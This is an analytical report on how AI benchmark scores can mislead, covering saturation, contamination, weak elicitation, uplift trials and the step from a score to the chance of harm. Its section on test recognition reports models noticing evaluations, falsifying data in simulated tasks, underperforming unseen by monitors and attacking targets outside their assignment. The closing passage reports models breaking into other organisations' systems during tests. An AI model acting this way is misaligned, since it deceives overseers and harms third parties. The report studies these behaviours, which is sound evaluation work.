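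Nearly saturated benchmarks also made it harder for the public to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some commentators pointed to the models' similar scores and argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. In June, Epoch AI attributed the disagreement partly to testers who had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to the many benchmarks that were close to saturated. Newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, then showed a clear gap between the models. Using an index of about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90% ranges were wide, at three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5.

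ExploitBench did not last long in this role, because Astra saturated it about three months later.

Companies that sell security testing had seen the problem earlier. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, told Axios that his company had found the public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that Armadin's agents surpassed all of them within four weeks. Armadin used extra training and human expertise, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could get from an unmodified model, but it is relevant to risk because attackers can add both too. Slater wants new tests to measure how much effort and money a long attack requires. In late June, Irregular released a harder benchmark of this kind, which includes tasks like reaching a restricted network.

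### FrontierMath

Mathematics is the best-documented case, because Epoch AI built FrontierMath to resist saturation. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for the first version in November 2024, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Reasoning models soon made progress, so Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025. Its contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each turned a research project of several weeks into a problem with an answer that a computer can check. Epoch AI warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

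| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected, June 2026 | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected, June 2026 | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected, June 2026 | 97.6% |

The second and third scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The others come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article by henry (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after 14 months.

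Part of the steep rise between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol came from repairs to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After mathematicians checked them, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. Without the review, the best models might have levelled off at around 60%, the share of problems that needed no repair. Observers could have mistaken this for a limit of AI.

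Tier 4 is also small. Epoch AI keeps two of the remaining 43 problems public and normally scores models on the other 41, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers and 90.2% to 37. A difference of three problems is about 1.4 standard errors, which isn't enough to show reliably that Astra is better than Fable 5. It would have been hard to separate the two models with so few problems even if the problems had been harder.

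### Why replacements are slow and expensive

Evaluators can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but making one takes more work as models become more capable. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. At $300 an hour, that would cost nearly $1 million, not including the work of writing the tasks and checking them for errors.

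The tasks also have to keep getting longer. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At that rate, a suite whose hardest tasks are eight times as long as the best model can currently manage would last for three doublings, or about 14 months. Building the suite takes up part of that time. A replacement with tasks twice as long needs twice as many hours of human timing, so the timing work grows about as fast as the models' abilities. AISI warns that its curve describes past results and is not a forecast, but a somewhat slower trend would only delay the problem.

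Testers can save money by using experts' estimates instead of timing people. AISI does this for well over half of its hacking tasks, but acknowledges that the estimates may be too high or too low. It has the fewest human timings for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

Difficult tests are also expensive to run. One run of FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark, costs roughly $20,000 per model, and extra attempts by a single model cost more than $200,000.

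### Larger, harder and changing tests

Adding questions is the simplest remedy, but it only partly works. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the ordinary standard error, which makes smaller differences between models detectable. However, if the new questions are as easy as the old ones, the models still have no room to score higher. A larger set can help rank the best models only if they still get some questions wrong.

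Harder questions do leave more room to tell strong models apart. AISI has kept its hacking tests useful since 2023 by moving from simple questions to puzzles and then to whole simulated networks. Testers can sometimes make an existing test harder with little work. When Anthropic examined its Firefox test, it found that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs. It removed them and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before, possibly because it had been wasting its attempts on those two bugs, which it could recognise as promising but couldn't exploit. Making a test harder can therefore also change what it measures.

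Akhtar and colleagues also recommend replacing questions regularly or rotating hidden subsets, so that developers have no fixed target. They cite Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing questions that current models get wrong, as an example of a test that resists saturation. Their evidence is qualitative. Changing the questions also makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. If a model scores 70% on this year's set and its predecessor scored 75% on last year's, we can't tell whether the model is worse or the questions are harder. To compare the two, testers have to run the old model on the new questions or keep some questions in both sets, but the shared questions become a fixed target again.

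Limiting how often developers can run a test protects it in a similar way. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, treat unlimited runs as a threat to a benchmark's longevity. They estimate that refusing to run tests on demand makes this failure 70% less likely. That figure comes from expert judgement rather than from observing benchmarks over time, so it is more useful for setting priorities than for predicting how long a protected test would last. All 26 benchmarks they examined had a significant weakness in at least one of five areas, including longevity, correctness and how easily users can understand the results.

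### Unsolved problems

Another approach is to use unsolved problems, since nobody can have trained a model on the answers. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes an earlier collection of open problems, explains that a fixed list provides a "denominator" because it shows how many important problems AI can't solve, whereas news reports mention only the successes.

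When the benchmark launched on 1 September, Astra solved two of its 68 problems and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). No model was close to a perfect score, but most were tied at zero. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were among those tied, so the results didn't show which of the two was better.

Low scores on this test are also weak evidence of a limit on a model's ability. Each attempt had a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and Astra solved three more problems when given more money and repeated attempts. Writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. A model may therefore understand how to solve a problem but run out of money or time before it finishes the Lean proof.

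By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) suggests leaving out the solved problems when testing models trained after the solutions appeared, and comparing all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but after only two months 51 problems remained, and every attempt to solve them so far had failed. The October proofs also came from an unreleased model, so public models' scores had given little warning of what a developer could already do internally.

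In hacking, the equivalent of an open problem is an unknown flaw in real software. In April, Anthropic began giving real-world tasks priority over fixed benchmarks. Such tasks are realistic and hard to exhaust, but results are hard to compare without a fixed list. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 average, after some companies had gained access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. The number of flaws found therefore depends on the budget and the condition of the software as well as the model.

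### Retiring a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a test. Developers now often decide this themselves, after their models have passed the test. Anthropic considered dropping hacking puzzles from its reports after Mythos Preview saturated nearly all of them. The introduction to its September card for Mythos 5.1 instead highlights ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox test and OSS-Fuzz, a test based on open-source software. The change made the results more informative, but a developer that chooses when to replace a test also controls which comparisons with older models remain possible.

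According to the slides, fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable because officials often can't update them as fast as the tests become outdated. A rule for when to retire a test would help more than a list, although the saturation index would be a poor trigger by itself because so many of its labels depend on one setting. The rule should also depend on what the test is used for. A test for ranking models could sensibly be retired when the leading scores differ by less than about two standard errors. A test for ruling out a dangerous capability should be retired as soon as models that are clearly below the threshold can pass it, even if their scores are still far apart.

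A retired test can still be useful for other models. Cybench no longer separates the strongest models, but it can show whether a small open model has caught up with them, or whether an update has made a model worse.

### When saturation means mastery

A benchmark can saturate without being flawed. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined ability, a cluster of scores near its ceiling may simply mean that the best models have mastered the task. FrontierMath somewhat supports this reading. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. But Astra scored 3% on the Erdős problems, which shows that a model can master one kind of mathematics without mastering another.

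The slides describe saturation on a test with known faults as the worst case, because people may believe the test has settled a question about capability when it hasn't. A high score then shows only that models are good at the test, which may not involve the ability it is supposed to measure.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, the most important result is that a model solves every task. If the model does this on a valid hacking test, that is evidence that it has the capability the test was designed to detect. A harder test could show how much further the model's ability extends, which would help in choosing safeguards, but it could not accurately rule out a capability the model already has.

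## How a score can misstate what a model can do

A benchmark can give a wrong score even when models are far from the maximum. Some errors make a model look more capable than it is, others make it look less capable, and one test can contain both. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, is an example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models had seen some of the answers in training, which raises scores, and that many of the automatic checks reject correct fixes, which lowers them. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, has stopped reporting scores on it.

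### Test questions in the training data

The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source projects. Their code is public, including the fixes, so AI developers are likely to train on it. A model can then recall a fix instead of working it out, a problem that researchers call contamination. To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

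This shows that contamination happened, but not how much it raised scores. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden checks required a specific setting name that the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. If such knowledge explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the score. The true figure could be higher, because remembered code also helps with ordinary tasks, or lower if some of the 31 were good guesses. The model would get none of this help when working on a company's code that has never been public.

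### Tuning towards a test and publishing the best result

Developers can also inflate a score without having the answers, by training a model on material that resembles the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. With the total amount of training fixed, raising the Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

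Chance alone can raise a score if a developer tests many versions and publishes the best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, but they also ran an experiment with Cohere's own models. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

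If all the versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best result will be too high by about

*σ* × *m*

on average, where *σ* is the standard error of one rating and *m* depends on the number of versions: 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. The best of 27 equally good models would therefore appear about 22 points better than it is.

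The inflation is smaller if the versions tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried, so they can't apply the correction. They can only work out how many hidden versions would be enough to remove the statistical support for a published lead. For one lead that Yang and Chen examined, three were enough. Even without hidden versions, 391 of the 394 differences they checked between neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, could be due to chance.

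Developers also report the best of several attempts by a single model. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts. That figure overstates what a customer gets from one request, but it is the right one for an attacker who can try five times and see which attempt worked. Scores from very expensive runs can also overstate what customers get. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

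Leaving out unfavourable results has a similar effect. The Arena let a few companies withhold the scores of their private versions, so the public never saw scores for most of Meta's 27 versions. Developers can also choose benchmarks selectively. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, with a standard error of 3 points for each difference. If it publishes only the five most favourable comparisons, its model will seem to be ahead by about 3.6 points on average. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently. Error bars would help too, but they are uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

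### Faulty questions

Faulty checks lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified much as wrong answer keys did on FrontierMath. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a check that required details the task never specified, such as the name of a function. The original quality control had missed these faults, even though three experts had reviewed each problem. If those 82 problems can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this slowdown may reflect the test more than the models.

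Faults can also raise a score. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. If all of those were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, yet the best score was 80.3%, so models must be passing some of the broken tasks. Some checks are so thin that an incomplete fix passes, which human reviewers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Models may also guess or remember requirements that the task leaves out. Nobody can tell whether 80.3% is too high or too low without going through the tasks.

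### Refusals counted as inability

Models with strong protections against misuse refuse some questions that they could answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how two testing companies scored these refusals. Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. The company published two sets of scores, one that counted every refusal as a failure and one that included answers from Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when Fable 5 declines. Artificial Analysis published only a score that combined both models’ answers, with Opus 4.8 handling about 8% of the tasks.

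Counting refusals as failures is a serious error for a regulator, because a score near zero caused by refusals doesn't show what the model could do if someone got around its protections. Anthropic therefore also tests helpful-only versions, which have no refusal training. The same scoring is reasonable for a biology company choosing a product, because a product that refuses won't do the company's work.

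### Weak elicitation

A score can be too low even when the questions are sound and the model makes a full attempt, because the tester gave it too little time, too few tries or the wrong tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores move when only these conditions change. The researchers, mainly at AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token limits than usual, automatically summarized earlier work so that the models could keep going, and let them submit new answers. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit.

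| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

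The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro may have risen so little partly because its usual limit was already generous and more time doesn't help with a broken task. In separate data on 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so even those scores are minimums.

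Part of the gain came from the scoring rule, which counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger limit added 15.5 points when the software gave models feedback on whether each answer was correct, but 8.3 points when it didn't. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker, who usually finds out whether an exploit worked, and the second to someone asking for expert advice, who often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

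Newer models made better use of the extra time. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models' scores generally kept improving. A tight limit therefore understates a new model's ability more than an old one's. This weakens comparisons with a safe reference model under the EU Code, because two models that tie at the usual limit could score very differently at a higher one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets instead of at a single limit.

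Raising the limit on how many tokens a model can use doesn't always improve its score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench hacking puzzles it failed, yet doubling the limit to 5 million tokens made little difference because the model used them unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher limits raised scores on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work. Testers therefore have to try a higher limit to find out whether the current one is lowering a model's score.

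Tools can matter as much as time, as Claude Opus 4.6's results with experimental tools and GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Extra training can raise scores further. The security company Armadin says it combined extra training with human expertise to get its agents past every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. This suggests that published scores for unmodified models understated what a small, skilled team could achieve in a month. However, some of the training may have tuned the agents to the tests, in which case they would perform less well on a real network. Armadin's co-founder, David Slater, doesn't treat the result as proof of real-world danger. He told Axios that the field was testing "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities".

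### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and measure it by counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted, usually in its written reasoning, or by asking the model directly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's results for two Claude models, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figure for a third.

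| Model | Tester | Mentioned a test unprompted | Identified a test when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research | 27.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 41.1% (50.6% at maximum reasoning effort) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 2.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | about 9% | – |

The testers used different scenarios, so only figures from the same tester are comparable. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, unprompted mentions of being tested fell while recognition of tests rose sharply. A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely few mentions in its own tests, and so treats them as a lower bound on how often the models recognised a test. In June 2026 Anthropic described awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

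Asking models directly whether a record comes from a test gives something closer to an upper bound on how often they recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent work, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. The method assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

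Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a study where adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another where models that voiced awareness often behaved more safely. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that adding or removing such thoughts had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. These results may all be right because they concern different models and behaviours. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that and controlling it are separate abilities. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but doesn't show that the result is false.

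Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra so often recognised tests and Apollo had little time for testing. In one simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

A simple model shows why the result is so hard to interpret. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *r* of tests. If it misbehaves in a fraction *q* of all test runs, its rate when it believes the situation is real is

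*p* = *q* / (1 − *r*)

With *q* = 0.17% and *r* = 41.1%, the true rate is only 0.29%, so the correction hardly matters. But if unstated recognition raises *r* to 99%, the true rate is 17%. We can't tell from the written reasoning which estimate is closer, because it includes only the recognition that the model puts into words.

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since the model may behave badly because it thinks nothing is real. AISI saw Astra attack simulated targets outside its assignment, and the model often considered whether the environment was a simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. It also noted that, in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

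Tests of ability are less vulnerable than tests of conduct to a model recognising that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test of conduct can choose to behave differently, but it can't choose to solve a problem that is beyond it. A genuine success is therefore good evidence of ability even if the model knew it was in a test. However, a model may use its knowledge of the test to cheat, which raises the score, or deliberately underperform, which lowers it. OpenAI found that when testers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without monitors reliably noticing, though this doesn't show that the model does so of its own accord. The possibility of deliberate underperformance mainly weakens developers' argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it failed the tests for it.

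### Who each error misleads

Scores that overstate a model's ability do the most harm to buyers. A company that chooses a model for its coding score may find that the model does worse on private code, or that the score came from the best of several attempts. For a regulator or safety team, an overstated score usually leads to unnecessary caution. An understated score is more dangerous for them because a model can appear to be below a capability threshold when it isn't. A buyer who underestimates a model misses a useful product, but can correct the mistake by trying it.

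An evaluation may therefore need to report two scores. Buyers need to know what the model does with ordinary settings, a normal budget and its refusals in place, while regulators need to know what it can do for a determined attacker. The EU Code requires elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers as well as the model's expected use.

Published reports often don't explain how testers tried to bring out a model's full abilities, a process called elicitation. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported some of their methods. Anthropic said which kinds of test used extra computing time, tools or helpful-only versions, which are trained not to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI didn't say which tests some of its techniques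 applied to. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Some developers may have disclosed more since then, but if a developer says nothing about its methods, a low score on a test for a dangerous ability doesn't show that the model lacks that ability.

Outside testers have been good at exposing scores that overstate a model's ability, which they can often do from public data or by rerunning the test. The researchers who examined Chatbot Arena needed only voting records and a few models of their own. Finding scores that understate ability takes more access. Apollo had three days with Astra and compared the model with GPT-5.5 because it couldn't see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic didn't release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so commercial testers couldn't evaluate it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language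 Models* mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. AISI's work on token limits shows that outsiders can find hidden ability when they have enough access and money.

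## From a score to the chance of harm

Even a perfectly accurate score doesn't tell a regulator how much harm to expect. Harm also depends on who would try to cause it and how often, what they could do without the model, which safeguards hold, how widely people use the model, and how bad a success would be. For deliberate misuse, these factors combine as

expected added harm = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S*

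where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *p*₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, *p*₀ is the chance that it succeeds by other means, and *S* is the average damage of a success. Because the formula subtracts *p*₀, it measures marginal risk.

A capability test is evidence only about *p*₁, which also depends on the skill of the person using the model. The number of attempts, *N*, depends on motive, price and availability. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating misuse immature and find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so *N* is often a guess.

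Safeguards reduce the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀. If they keep a share *g* of attackers from getting useful help, and those attackers use other means instead, the difference shrinks to (1 − *g*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀). Safeguards that deny useful help to nine attackers in ten therefore remove 90% of the added harm. They do much less for a model whose files anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

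General benchmarks provide little of this information. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, had an AI judge sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice lists. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own. The six benchmarks mostly tested general knowledge and reasoning, and developers run separate tests for some of the missing abilities. The result shows only that popular benchmarks can't replace those tests.

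### Two invented models

The table applies the formula to two new models. In both cases the baseline is the developer's previous model, which attackers can already use.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Knowledge of virology | Single steps of a network attack |
| Rise in score | 40% to 90% | 90% to 93% |
| Attempts per year | 20 | 100,000 |
| Success rate with the old model | 1.0% | 3.4% |
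| Success rate with the new model | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Damage per success | €100 million | €10,000 |
| Expected added harm per year | €2 million | about €64 million |

Model A's score more than doubles, but the people trying to misuse it mostly fail because they lack laboratory skill and materials, which better answers do little to provide. Model B gains only three points, but an attack with it has 32 steps that must all succeed. Its success rate therefore rises from 0.90³² ≈ 3.4% to 0.93³² ≈ 9.8%, assuming the steps are independent and attackers can't retry a failed one. Retries would raise both rates and could narrow the gap between them.

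The comparison depends heavily on severity. If a success with Model A caused €10 billion of damage instead of €100 million, its expected added harm would be €200 million a year, three times that of Model B. That harm would come from one extra disaster every 50 years on average, so decades without one would be little evidence that the risk was low. For rare catastrophes, both *N* and *S* are very uncertain, and a small change in the success rate can greatly change the expected harm.

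### Novices in a biology laboratory

An uplift study measures *p*₁ − *p*₀ directly by giving the model to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public one in a physical biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who graded the work didn't know which group it came from.

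The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The models were chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks and ran without the filters that block dangerous requests, so neither weak models nor refusals obviously explains why the group with AI did no better.

The AI group did better at some of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, and used it to estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6.

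So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The confidence interval for the main outcome includes rates as high as 17% in the AI group, so the trial doesn't show that AI gave no help. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how easy the tasks were and how much the models would help.

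Participants' behaviour suggests why good benchmark scores didn't carry over to lab work. Experts who know the right terms write the benchmark questions, whereas novices may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the harder tasks. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a manual technique. Heavier users within the AI group did no better at cell culture, so more practice with AI might not have helped.

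The trial also simplified the work. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and these steps would make success harder for a real attacker. But a real attacker might be more skilled than the participants, have more time or use specialised software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial's results also describe an old generation of models. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last weeks. By the time the results appeared on 18 February 2026, six months after the final session, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

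A second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices only on computer-based tasks and found a very different result. Novices with access to several frontier models beat those without on seven of eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The difference between the trials suggests that AI helps novices much more with the planning and analysis behind an experiment than with the experiment itself. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a trial of people using a chatbot may understate what an agent could do on digital tasks on its own.

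### Experienced software developers

METR measured the same kind of gap in ordinary programming in a 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

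The developers mainly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The work ran from February to June 2025, and METR published the results on 10 July, which is fast for a trial. But Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May, so the results already described the previous generation of models. The developers were also experts working on code they knew well, so they had less to gain from a model's knowledge than a newcomer would.

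METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported on 24 February that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

The estimates are probably too low because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to be missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, in case they were randomly assigned to be done without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity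 experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. If the missing tasks were mostly of this kind, the true speedup was larger.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers more by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. Control groups become harder to recruit as a tool becomes more useful. An uplift study of a legal, popular activity may therefore be least reliable when the uplift is large.

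### The Remote Labor Index

Tests that resemble real work can show the same gap without a control group. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent passes if reviewers judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Around the same time, the best models fixed roughly three-quarters of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, although some of that score came from memorization.

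Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort, scored 41.3%, about 16 times the best score 13 months earlier. Someone who took the earlier 2.5% as proof that agents couldn't do paid work would have been right at the time but badly wrong a year later.

A pass-or-fail standard can produce this pattern. A project that is 90% finished counts as a failure, so agents may improve for a long time without passing, then pass many projects at once after a modest further improvement. The same applies to Model B's 32-step attack.

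Frontier models also still differ widely. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in Anthropic's comparison, half of Fable 5.2's score, despite a perfect score on ExploitBench and 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. People discount benchmark scores because real work is harder, and the 41.3% score is evidence that this discount can shrink quickly. The index doesn't measure harm, however, so 41.3% is not the chance that an attack succeeds.

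### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026 four leading developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during hacking tests, though nobody had decided to attack those organisations. The expected harm from such accidents is the number of times people run the model, multiplied by the chance that it does something harmful in each run and by the damage that follows.

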